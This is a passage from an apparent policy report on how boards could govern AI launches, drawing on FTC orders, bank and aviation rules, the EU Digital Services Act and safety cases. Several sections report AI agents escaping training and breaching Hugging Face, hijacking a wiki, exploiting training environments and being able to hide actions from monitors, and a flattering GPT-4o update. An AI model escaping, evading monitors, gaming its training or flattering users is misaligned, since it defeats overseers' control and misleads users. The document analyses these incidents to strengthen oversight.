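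In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and follow a stricter order for 20 years. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the stricter order into effect, with two of the five commissioners dissenting. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) said the agreement had already brought fundamental changes.

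The order requires Facebook to have a privacy committee of independent directors who understand compliance and can read a privacy policy. The committee must meet at least four times a year. Management briefs it each quarter, and it then talks to an outside assessor without managers present. Facebook needs the committee's approval to appoint privacy compliance officers, and only a majority of the committee can remove them.

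Committee members also have some protection from Mark Zuckerberg. Removing one for good-faith work on privacy takes two-thirds of the votes, which FTC (2019) noted was more than he held. The board can add or remove committee members only if a separate committee of independent directors recommends it. Zuckerberg can still withhold his vote from a director at the next election. But a Meta director who objects to a product on privacy grounds is better protected than one who objects because it might harm people in some other way.

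Facebook must carry out a privacy review before it introduces any "new or modified product, service, or practice". For riskier products, including anything directed at minors, staff must state in writing what information the product collects, what could go wrong and which safeguards apply. They must also list the safeguards they knew of but did not use, and explain why they rejected each one. This requirement is valuable because product teams otherwise have little reason to mention rejected safeguards. Covering every modification also avoids arguments over whether a change is "major", the word that left OpenAI's committee with little basis for reviewing the GPT-4o update.

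In these reviews, staff rather than directors decide whether to approve a product, reject it or attach conditions. Compliance officers summarise the riskier reviews every quarter for the chief executive and send the assessor the full set at least three weeks before it meets the committee. The FTC's fact sheet says the committee will review all material privacy decisions, but the order gives it briefings and meetings and no vote on a product.

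The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the compliance officers certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies, and each year that the company has obeyed the whole order. Zuckerberg may rely only on his own knowledge, certificates from the staff who run the programme and the written material he receives under the order. He can therefore sign honestly without having checked anything. Certification has some value further down the company, where a manager who knows of a problem must decide whether to sign a statement that there isn't one.

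The assessor has a better claim to independence than PwC had. Facebook selects the firm, but the privacy committee and an FTC official must approve it. The assessor may not base any finding mainly on management's word, must describe the evidence it examined, and cannot withhold its papers from the FTC by calling them confidential. The FTC can also demand sworn reports and documents within 14 days, question staff under oath, interview any employee who agrees, and have its investigators pose as ordinary users. The White House Accord lets each AI developer choose an auditor and contains no comparable conditions.

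The order covers information about users. It was in force when Meta's staff approved guidance that let chatbots talk romantically to children, and nothing public suggests that it hindered the approval. A privacy review of such a chatbot would examine what the company did with the child's messages, and the chatbot could pass without anyone looking at its replies.

### The FTC's accusations and Meta's reply

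In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the second order as well. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relies heavily on the first report by the new assessor, Protiviti, which covered October 2020 to April 2021. Protiviti thought the foundations of an effective programme were in place but found so many gaps that "substantial additional work is required". Almost all the detail is redacted in the public version, but the visible headings include risk assessment, the review of new products and the control of outside developers, the issue that had led to the previous case.

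The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misled its users. In 2018 the company said it would stop sending people's data to apps they had not used for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. Messenger Kids was supposed to let children under 13 communicate only with contacts a parent had approved, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts.

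This evidence against the 2020 programme is weaker than it seems, because Protiviti was describing the programme's first six months, and the Messenger Kids errors ended in July 2019, before the new order took effect. Those errors are better evidence against the 2012 programme, which was supposed to be working at the time. Protiviti did report gaps, which suggests that the stricter rules for assessors had some effect.

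The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps. Meta would also have been barred from making money from the data of users under 18. The pause would give an outsider control over launches, but it would apply equally to a dangerous product and to a new button on Instagram, and a gap in staff training could hold up both. An assessor who knew that finding a material gap would halt releases across a company of Meta's size might become reluctant to report one.

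Meta contests all of this and filed a formal response in April 2024 (Meta, 2024). At an FTC hearing in November, its lawyer said Meta "vigorously" disputed the allegations but argued that they were irrelevant because the FTC had no authority to reopen the order in this way (FTC, 2024). MediaPost's *Meta Can't Halt FTC Bid To Restrict Use Of Teens' Data* quotes a spokesperson who called the FTC's claims about the privacy programme "without merit".

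The dispute has since been about who may change the order. A federal judge first ruled that he had no jurisdiction over Meta's challenge, but an appeals court revived it in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026) reported the government's reply that Meta had negotiated the settlement under a law that lets the FTC modify its own orders. *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that Meta's lawyer was still arguing on November 12, 2026 that the court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement. The question of jurisdiction remains unresolved more than three years after the accusation.

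State attorneys general took a different approach in a case about harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* describes a settlement of August 2026 under which Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. Much of the settlement prescribes results. Meta must by default keep teenagers off its social networks between midnight and 6 am, limit them to two hours a day and hide the number of likes. Meta and a committee of the states together choose an auditor, who publishes summaries. This model may prove more enforceable, because an auditor can check whether a 14-year-old can open Instagram at 1 am far more easily than whether a privacy programme is "comprehensive".

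X wants to end its own mandatory programme. In June, FTC (2026) sought public comment on a petition to end the 2022 order against Twitter (now X) by the end of 2026. The petition argues that the old company no longer exists, that everyone responsible for its failures has left and that the order costs millions of dollars for no purpose.

The Twitter order provides the best direct evidence that one of these programmes changed a company's behaviour. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that Elon Musk had instructed staff to give outside journalists full access to the company's systems soon after he bought Twitter. Long-serving security employees feared that this would break the order and restricted what the journalists could see. Users' data stayed private because a few employees knew the rules and were willing to apply them to the owner. Twitter's heads of privacy, security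 and compliance had all resigned within two weeks of the takeover.

### A compliance function for ChatGPT

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and staff to do its work. The head of compliance is a senior manager who reports directly to the company's board and cannot be removed without its approval. The board must approve the company's risk policies at least once a year and spend enough time on them.

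These rules now apply to an AI chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated August 31, 2026, classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The Commission's reasoning, quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, was that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that both answers prompts and searches the web. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reported that ChatGPT was the first chatbot to receive the designation and that its search feature had about 159 million monthly users in the EU.

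OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, which are the harms that the White House Accord leaves out. Outside auditors will examine its compliance every year. The Commission can investigate how ChatGPT works and fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Act also requires a risk assessment before a company deploys any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. OpenAI's staff will be the first to judge what is "critical", so the term could cause the same problem as "major" does for releases.

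In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the questions the designation raises to be answered only as supervision proceeds. One that matters here is which board Article 41 refers to. The duty falls on the company that provides the service in Europe, which for American groups is usually an Irish subsidiary. If the head of compliance reports to the subsidiary's directors, a warning might never reach the people in San Francisco who approve launches.

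Grok is an early and discouraging example. Grok itself is not designated under the Act, but X has been since 2023, so X was already supposed to have an independent compliance function when Grok began altering photographs to undress the people in them. Since January 2026, the Commission has been investigating whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. It is not publicly known whether anyone consulted X's head of compliance, or what advice they gave. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other matters, including its misleading blue ticks. The Commission has not yet fined any company for a weak compliance function.

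| Programme | Board's task | Responsible officer | Independent test | Regulator's access | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank anti-money-laundering rules | Approve the written programme | Compliance officer | Internal audit or outside firm | Examiners can see nearly all records | Fines, prosecution, limits on growth | TD left most transactions unmonitored despite warnings |
| OCC heightened standards | Approve risk limits, challenge management, protect the risk officer | Chief risk executive | Internal audit, at least yearly | Examiners inside the largest banks | Required plan, then binding order and fines | Wells Fargo's abuses continued under them |
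| Aviation safety management systems | None in the FAA rule | Accountable executive who controls money and staff | Company's own audits; FAA inspectors | Inspections and records | Civil penalties; action on certificates | Good years for airlines; missing bolts at Boeing |
| FTC order against Facebook | Independent committee oversees privacy and meets the assessor alone | Privacy compliance officers; chief executive also certifies | Outside assessor, every two years | Documents, sworn testimony, undercover tests | Fines for violations; a stricter order | First assessment found many gaps; litigation continues |
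| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Approve risk policies yearly and give them enough time | Head of compliance | Outside audit, yearly | Data requests, inspections, interviews | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Too early for ChatGPT; did not prevent the Grok images on X |

### What the failures have in common

Scandals alone are not enough to judge whether these programmes work, because regulators often impose them after something has gone wrong. Facebook and Twitter received orders because they had already broken the law, and banks and aircraft makers got stricter rules after disasters. Companies with programmes can therefore look worse than companies without them, even if the programmes help. Successes are also hard to see, since banks do not announce the money laundering they prevent.

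Most of the failures nevertheless began with a known problem. TD's auditors had reported the weak monitoring, and Boeing had already tried to fix its rules on removing parts. The programmes required someone to find the problem and report it to someone senior, but did much less to make anyone finish fixing it. A board can help with little effort by keeping a list of open findings, with a deadline and an owner for each, and asking internal audit which ones are late.

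In nearly every case, the wrong people had authority. TD's compliance staff did not control their own budget, and Wells Fargo's risk staff deferred to the division they were watching. Aviation makes the person who controls the money responsible, but that person also has the strongest reason to keep production moving. Zuckerberg's certificates have the same drawback. The OCC's arrangement, in which directors protect the risk officer's job and pay, looks better than either on the evidence from banks. But it is also the easiest for a chief executive with a majority of the votes to undo, which is why the Facebook order has a two-thirds rule.

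Delay was the other common feature. TD's programme was deficient for about a decade before the guilty plea. The FTC settled its claim that Facebook had violated its first order seven years after issuing it, and the assessor under the second order reports only every two years. A frontier AI developer can replace its main model several times in two years, so an auditor on that timetable would mostly examine products that are no longer in use.

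## How could a board control a launch from approval to withdrawal?

A board can control a launch without managing it by setting the main rules before anyone is committed to a launch date. It needs to decide how much risk is acceptable, which releases need its vote, who can stop a release, and how the company would withdraw a product. OpenAI has built versions of several of these controls since the Hugging Face attack, and large banks have others. No developer seems to have combined them in one system that covers ordinary products as well as catastrophic risks.

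### A limit, a short list and some gates

The board starts with a written limit on risk. Safety frameworks already contain limits of a sort. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, rules out deploying a model at the High threshold until its risks are "sufficiently minimized", but management decides what "sufficiently" means, usually when it most wants to launch. The framework also leaves out many risks. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company prioritises a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be instant or impossible to undo. A chatbot that slowly made lonely people more dependent on it would probably not qualify, however many people it affected.

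A more usable limit specifies a harm, a group of people and a number. A board might say that no more than one in 10,000 users who show signs of planning suicide may receive a reply that encourages or assists it. Directors will not want to sign this, because it accepts in writing that the chatbot will give some terrible replies. But any company that launches a chatbot has already accepted some of these replies, and without a written limit nobody has to say how many.

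For some risks, such as a model helping to build a weapon, a board can't usefully set a maximum rate. The limit has to describe a capability and the safeguards it requires. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something like this for the whole industry. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't reflect some improvements. Perplexity also doesn't measure how a product affects its users, so a board would need other limits for that.

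The board then makes a short list of the decisions it keeps for itself or its safety committee. Reasonable candidates are releasing a model that crosses a danger threshold, launching a product aimed at children, publishing weights that the company can never recall, overriding the risk officer, and changing the limit. Management decides the rest through launch gates that get stricter as the risk rises.

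| Release | Who approves it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit that leaves safety instructions alone | Product lead | Passed automatic tests and a logged change |
| Behaviour update, or a prompt edit that affects safety | Risk officer | Tests of the exact version; a plan for staged release |
| New model below the danger thresholds, new tool or new channel | Chief executive and risk officer together | Written safety argument, with notice to the committee |
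| Anything on the board's reserved list | Board committee | The safety argument, internal audit's comments and a one-page report |

The second gate would have caught the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people, which OpenAI thought too minor to announce. Classification is the weak point, because a product team in a hurry will tend to think its change doesn't affect safety. Internal audit should therefore check a random sample of the changes in the lowest grade to see whether they were graded correctly.

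### A risk officer who doesn't need permission

The risk officer can stop any release, and only the committee can lift the stop. To make that power effective, the committee appoints the officer, sets their pay and alone can dismiss them, much as the rules for large US banks require. The officer meets the directors without the chief executive present and can call the committee's chair at any time. The officer should not work for the head of research, unlike OpenAI's safety teams, which currently do.

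*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, proposed that four groups sign off on any risky deployment and that each have a "big red button" for emergencies. It contrasted this with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not prevent. Extra vetoes help most when the people who hold them answer to different bosses. Four executives who report to the same chief executive and own shares in the company may add little more protection than one.

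### Safety cases as evidence

The officer and the committee still need a way to judge whether a release is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The context matters to a board because a safety case for a developer's own app does not cover the developer's API.

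Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that a developer could make into four kinds, and each suggests a question for directors:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe. How hard did the testers try to bring out the ability?
- The model could do it, but controls would stop it. Who tried to beat the controls, and did they work for the team that built them?
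- The model could do it but can be trusted not to. Could it tell that it was being tested?
- Credible AI advisers vouch for it. Why should anyone believe the advisers? (Clymer and colleagues reserve this argument for much more powerful systems.)

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write safety cases before training frontier models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposals for tamper-proof records of what agents do and for limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would each have a veto over a training run. The research executives in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and the run would pause automatically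 if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

This would give a board something to test, but the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that the full list would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. A research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist hold the vetoes, and he would ideally add the board and some technical staff. He is right about the largest runs, but directors could not keep up with the routine ones. They could still read the dissents that the proposal asks for, in which staff explain beforehand how a run might go wrong, and these should reach the committee unedited.

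OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. A committee that wants to see every case should not rely on this wording, because "may" does not guarantee review.

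Many directors could not follow a safety case from end to end. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such cases, expects that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. But a director can pick the claim the argument most depends on and ask how it could be wrong. For example, a director could ask this about the claim that OpenAI's monitors would catch an agent trying to escape. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

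A bank executive with no training in AI could ask whether the designers already knew about the attack they were testing against. They did, which makes the replay weaker evidence than it seems. The response to a real escape in September is better evidence, because the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the repairs. A director could reasonably refuse to vote until someone had verified them.

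Asking good questions is not enough if nobody on the committee knows whether a biology test measures anything relevant to weapons. The committee therefore needs at least two technically able members and money to hire its own experts.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Somebody also has to check whether the safety case is true, and Schuett argues that internal audit should do it. A risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the officer's figures.

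He gives four reasons why a developer's tests might mislead. The company may never have run the right test. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run tests during training often built the model and want to ship it. And most tests measure only what a model does, which would be unreliable evidence if a model learned to behave well under observation. Auditors could question how staff choose tests, compare those tests with other developers', and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also try to predict later results from earlier ones to see how well they generalise.

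The auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Its staff have a strong reason to judge the safeguards adequate, because a pause would set the company back badly. An engineer who feared retaliation could also take a concern to internal audit, which is independent of management but can keep secrets inside the company.

Schuett concedes that audit has three limits. It creates friction, and he thinks it could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Senior managers can informally capture the auditors, even if the auditors are formally independent. And few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Schuett does not think these limits outweigh the benefits. On friction, he points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in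 market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration, but a one-day fall in share price is weak evidence that an auditor would have noticed the mistakes.

The problem of skills looks the hardest. An auditor who cannot read the test code will end up checking that a meeting took place.

One part of Schuett's argument has become stronger. He warned that directors who receive many uncoordinated reports can tire of them and miss gaps, but when he wrote there was little outside checking to coordinate. OpenAI now has four embedded evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, unfinished versions of models and access to monitoring systems. OpenAI also needs auditors under the White House Accord and the EU's Digital Services Act. Someone has to notice when one of these evaluators or auditors tested a model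 without its filters and another tested a different version with them, and internal audit is the natural choice.

### Could an ethics board do the same work?

Schuett also counts ethics boards among the outside checks a developer needs. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), which he wrote with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, breaks the design into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has.

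In practice, the most trouble has come over whether a board's decisions bind the company. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, voted 8 to 4 against a trial of Taser-armed drones. In 2022 the company announced the drones anyway, and nine board members resigned. Google dissolved its outside AI council in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, when staff objected to one of the members.

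An ethics board that can only advise is therefore a poor substitute for a committee of directors, but it can supply knowledge that directors lack. In the suicide example, psychiatrists on an ethics board could define which replies count as dangerous, and the committee could write their definition into the limit.

A directors' committee can also become a formality if its papers arrive the night before a vote or the company has already announced the launch date. Not For Private Gain called the Hugging Face attack the most significant test yet of OpenAI's arrangements, and nothing public shows what the committee did about it. A committee can protect itself by refusing to consider a launch on less than a week's notice, except in an emergency, and it should never treat silence as consent. It can also publish each year how many launches it reviewed, delayed or approved with conditions, and have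 internal audit check that management met the conditions. A year in which the committee set no conditions and asked no awkward questions would be worrying. A lack of refusals alone proves little, since managers may have fixed problems beforehand.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer tests an updated chatbot in 3,000 simulated conversations about a dangerous situation and finds no bad replies. This puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the true failure rate, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 clean results is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same bound. If 800 million users each met the situation once, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 800,000 bad replies. The real number could be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that.

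The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A company that made its 3,000 conversations by rewording 30 scripts has closer to 30 independent tests.

Most situations arise for only some users, so a board needs to know how many people are exposed to each. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users. That makes about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap. The 800,000 failures that the tests could not exclude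 would exceed the number of people in the first group.

If the 3,000 tests simulated users who were planning suicide, the same bound applies to the 1.2 million and allows up to 1,200 dangerous replies a week. That is far fewer than 800,000, but each reply would go to someone in danger.

In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. It would be wrong to apply the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. For real conversations about suicide, OpenAI published only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of unsatisfactory replies. The board needs the rate itself, because a 65% fall could take it from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

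The limit also needs a narrow definition of failure. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so only replies that nearly any clinician would call dangerous should count as failures.

### A staged release with stopping rules

The 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate, which is ten times the limit of one in 10,000. The developer would need about 30,000 such tests to meet the limit, and it should run them because failures in a simulation don't hurt anyone. The release should still start small, because real users do things that simulated users don't.

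The stages below assume that the developer picks users at random, that each user at risk has one relevant conversation a week, and that reviewers find every dangerous reply.

| Users who get the update | At-risk users reached each week | Dangerous replies expected each week at the limit | Stop if a week brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (800,000) | 1,200 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1% (8 million) | 12,000 | 1.2 | 4 |
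| 10% (80 million) | 120,000 | 12 | 20 |
| Everyone | 1.2 million | 120 | 143 |

A model exactly at the limit would trigger the first rule by chance in about 11% of weeks, and each of the other rules in 2% or 3%. A model ten times worse would have a 70% chance of being stopped in its first week and would almost certainly be stopped in a week at the second stage.

Before releasing the update to more than 1% of users, the developer should have evidence that it meets the limit, even if nothing has triggered a stop. Three weeks at 1% without a dangerous reply would give 36,000 clean conversations and an upper bound of about 0.008% on the rate of dangerous replies. One dangerous reply would extend the wait to four weeks, and two would extend it to six. A statistician should set the schedule in advance, since checking every week and moving on at the first good result makes the evidence look stronger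 than it is.

Real data would be messier, partly because developers often give new features first to paying customers, who may differ from other users. OpenAI warns that a detector for rare conversations has to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. The developer can plant known cases in the data to estimate how many its detector misses, and tighten the stopping numbers accordingly. Weekly counts won't detect dependence on a chatbot, which may take months to develop, so the developer would have to follow the same users over time.

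Before the first stage, the committee could receive a single page with these entries:

1. The decision requested, who recommends it, and what a month's delay would cost.
2. The exact model version, prompt, filters, channels and users covered, with any difference from what the staff tested.
3. The board's limit, the number of tests and failures, and the upper bound expressed in people: "30,000 tests, no failures, up to 120 dangerous replies a week at full release".
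4. The main safety argument in a few sentences, and the claim on which it most depends.
5. The risk officer's opinion and the most serious dissent, both in their authors' own words.
6. What internal audit checked, what it could not check, and which earlier findings remain open.
7. The stages, the stopping numbers, and the name of the person on duty who can stop the release.
8. How long withdrawal took in the last drill on each channel, and what the company cannot recall.

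Directors can ask for the documents behind any line. The page is short so that nobody can bury the dissent on page 80.

### When an approval runs out

The committee approves a particular version for particular users, so it should reopen the decision after some changes. These include a behaviour update, a prompt edit that affects safety, a weaker filter, a new tool or channel, and a move into a new age group or language. The committee should also reopen the decision if a stopping rule is breached or outside research undermines the safety case. Even if none of this happens, the approval should expire after a fixed period.

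OpenAI already has triggers of this kind for its model reports. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with catastrophic and systemic risks, so a prompt edit that made ChatGPT respond worse to distressed users might not trigger a revision.

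Approvals can slow down urgent repairs. If a developer finds its chatbot encouraging self-harm, the engineer on duty should be free to restore an earlier approved version or switch a feature off at once, then tell the risk officer within a day. A new filter or prompt is riskier, because a hurried one might also block the number of a crisis line. It could go live immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the risk officer has seen test results and approved it. Anything that loosens a safeguard has to wait for normal approval.

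### Watching the release and taking it back

OpenAI's rules for monitoring agents sensibly make pausing the default after a serious alert. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that when an alert suggests an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A board should therefore be wary of any plan that monitors only the models management already considers dangerous.

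Directors should hear about near misses as well as breaches. Not For Private Gain traces the Hugging Face attack to a problem two months earlier, when models learned to exploit their training environment. Mowshowitz wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident. A committee that relied on a definition that narrow would miss events it should see.

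OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a withdrawal followed by a fresh approval. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. Staff turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that could pause a session. They then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access. A withdrawn consumer product should also return to a small group of users first.

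A company finds out whether it can withdraw a product by practising the withdrawal. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, called for safety drills, and the company has since built a "Control Room" that can stop its research workloads within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Withdrawing a product is harder than stopping research, because the previous version has to be ready to run at full scale, with filters that still work on it. Other companies' software may also depend on the new version, and some users who have grown attached to it will be distressed.

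Twice a year, the risk officer should order an unannounced drill in which someone other than the chief executive gives the instruction to withdraw. Staff would move a small share of real traffic back to the old version, time the change on each channel and report the results to the committee. Speed matters because a fully released update ten times worse than the limit would produce about 170 dangerous replies a day. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o roughly three days after the flattering update had reached everyone, and the restoration took about a day. At 170 a day, the same four-day delay would bring nearly 700 dangerous replies.

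## How could a board control what the company says in public?

Even when a safety committee approves a launch based on accurate papers, launch gates don't stop the chief executive from misdescribing the product to millions of people that afternoon. The people behind the misleading claims discussed below mostly seem to have believed them, but they published before anyone who knew better had checked. Companies can also speak too late, as when they keep quiet about an accident while they establish the facts. A board therefore has to slow down statements that promote or reassure and speed up warnings.

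### What the law already forbids

The narrowest rule is the one written specifically for AI developers, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which is part of SB 53. It bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. The ban covers any statement on these subjects, whether in a system card or an executive's post. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely calls a model safe without having looked at the tests could still break the law.

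But California's SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also come about in particular ways. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists, among others, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. An executive could therefore exaggerate a model's skill at mathematics, or how well it treats teenagers, without violating the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An awkward side effect of the ban is that cautious lawyers will tell executives to refuse to discuss the subject in interviews, so that they cannot mislead anyone about it.

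The FTC has a much broader power to act against any claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and it doesn't have to prove intent. The company must have had a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, of advertising it as 98% accurate when independent tests on ordinary writing found 53%. According to the FTC, Workado had trained the detector only to classify academic writing. The company in the earlier email assistant example made the same mistake, because it measured its filter in the app and customers read the figure as covering the API. The FTC's main weakness is that it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking a later order.

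Securities law protects investors, including those in private companies. In 2025 US authorities accused the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

Directors face more legal risk once a company sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material error in the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors are personally liable for such an error unless they can show that they made a reasonable investigation. If the prospectus describes a model's safeguards, directors need to know how the company tested those safeguards.

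The law also limits promotion around an offering. Before a company files its registration statement, it may not publicly offer its shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets "offer" broadly to include publicity that builds interest in them. After filing, the company must generally make written offers through the prospectus. The law lets it keep publishing the ordinary factual information it has always given customers, but this protection doesn't cover forecasts. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders during the company's 2004 offering, Google added the whole interview to its prospectus. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both been preparing to sell shares, could still announce a new model during this period, but a post predicting that the model will soon do most of the world's research would be much riskier.

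### The disclosure committee

Listed companies in the US must have "disclosure controls", which are procedures for getting important information to the people who write the company's reports in time for them to use it. In 2002 the SEC recommended, but did not require, that companies set up a disclosure committee for this. Its members are managers, usually including the general counsel, the chief accountant and someone responsible for risk.

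Before each quarterly report, department heads confirm in writing that their part of the draft is complete. The committee compares the draft with what the department heads have told it, decides what investors need to know, and takes unresolved questions to the chief executive and the finance chief. The board's audit committee reviews the result. The two executives then sign certificates that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statements. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate can face up to 20 years in prison.

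The threat has proved hard to carry out. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried over a false certificate, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the 2002 reforms and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved but that the evidence about the cause was weak.

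A smaller case may be more useful to an AI developer. In 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurer, that its website was exposing customers' documents. Executives issued statements to the press and investors without knowing that their own security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it. In 2021 the SEC fined the company about $488,000 for having no adequate way to pass that information to executives. An AI developer could have the same problem, because the spokesperson who describes an incident may never have met the engineer who knows that an agent escaped.

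Disclosure controls are designed for investor filings, so they don't automatically cover a blog post about a benchmark. A developer could extend them by asking the people who ran the tests to certify that a system card describes the version the company is about to release.

### A principal's approval at US brokers

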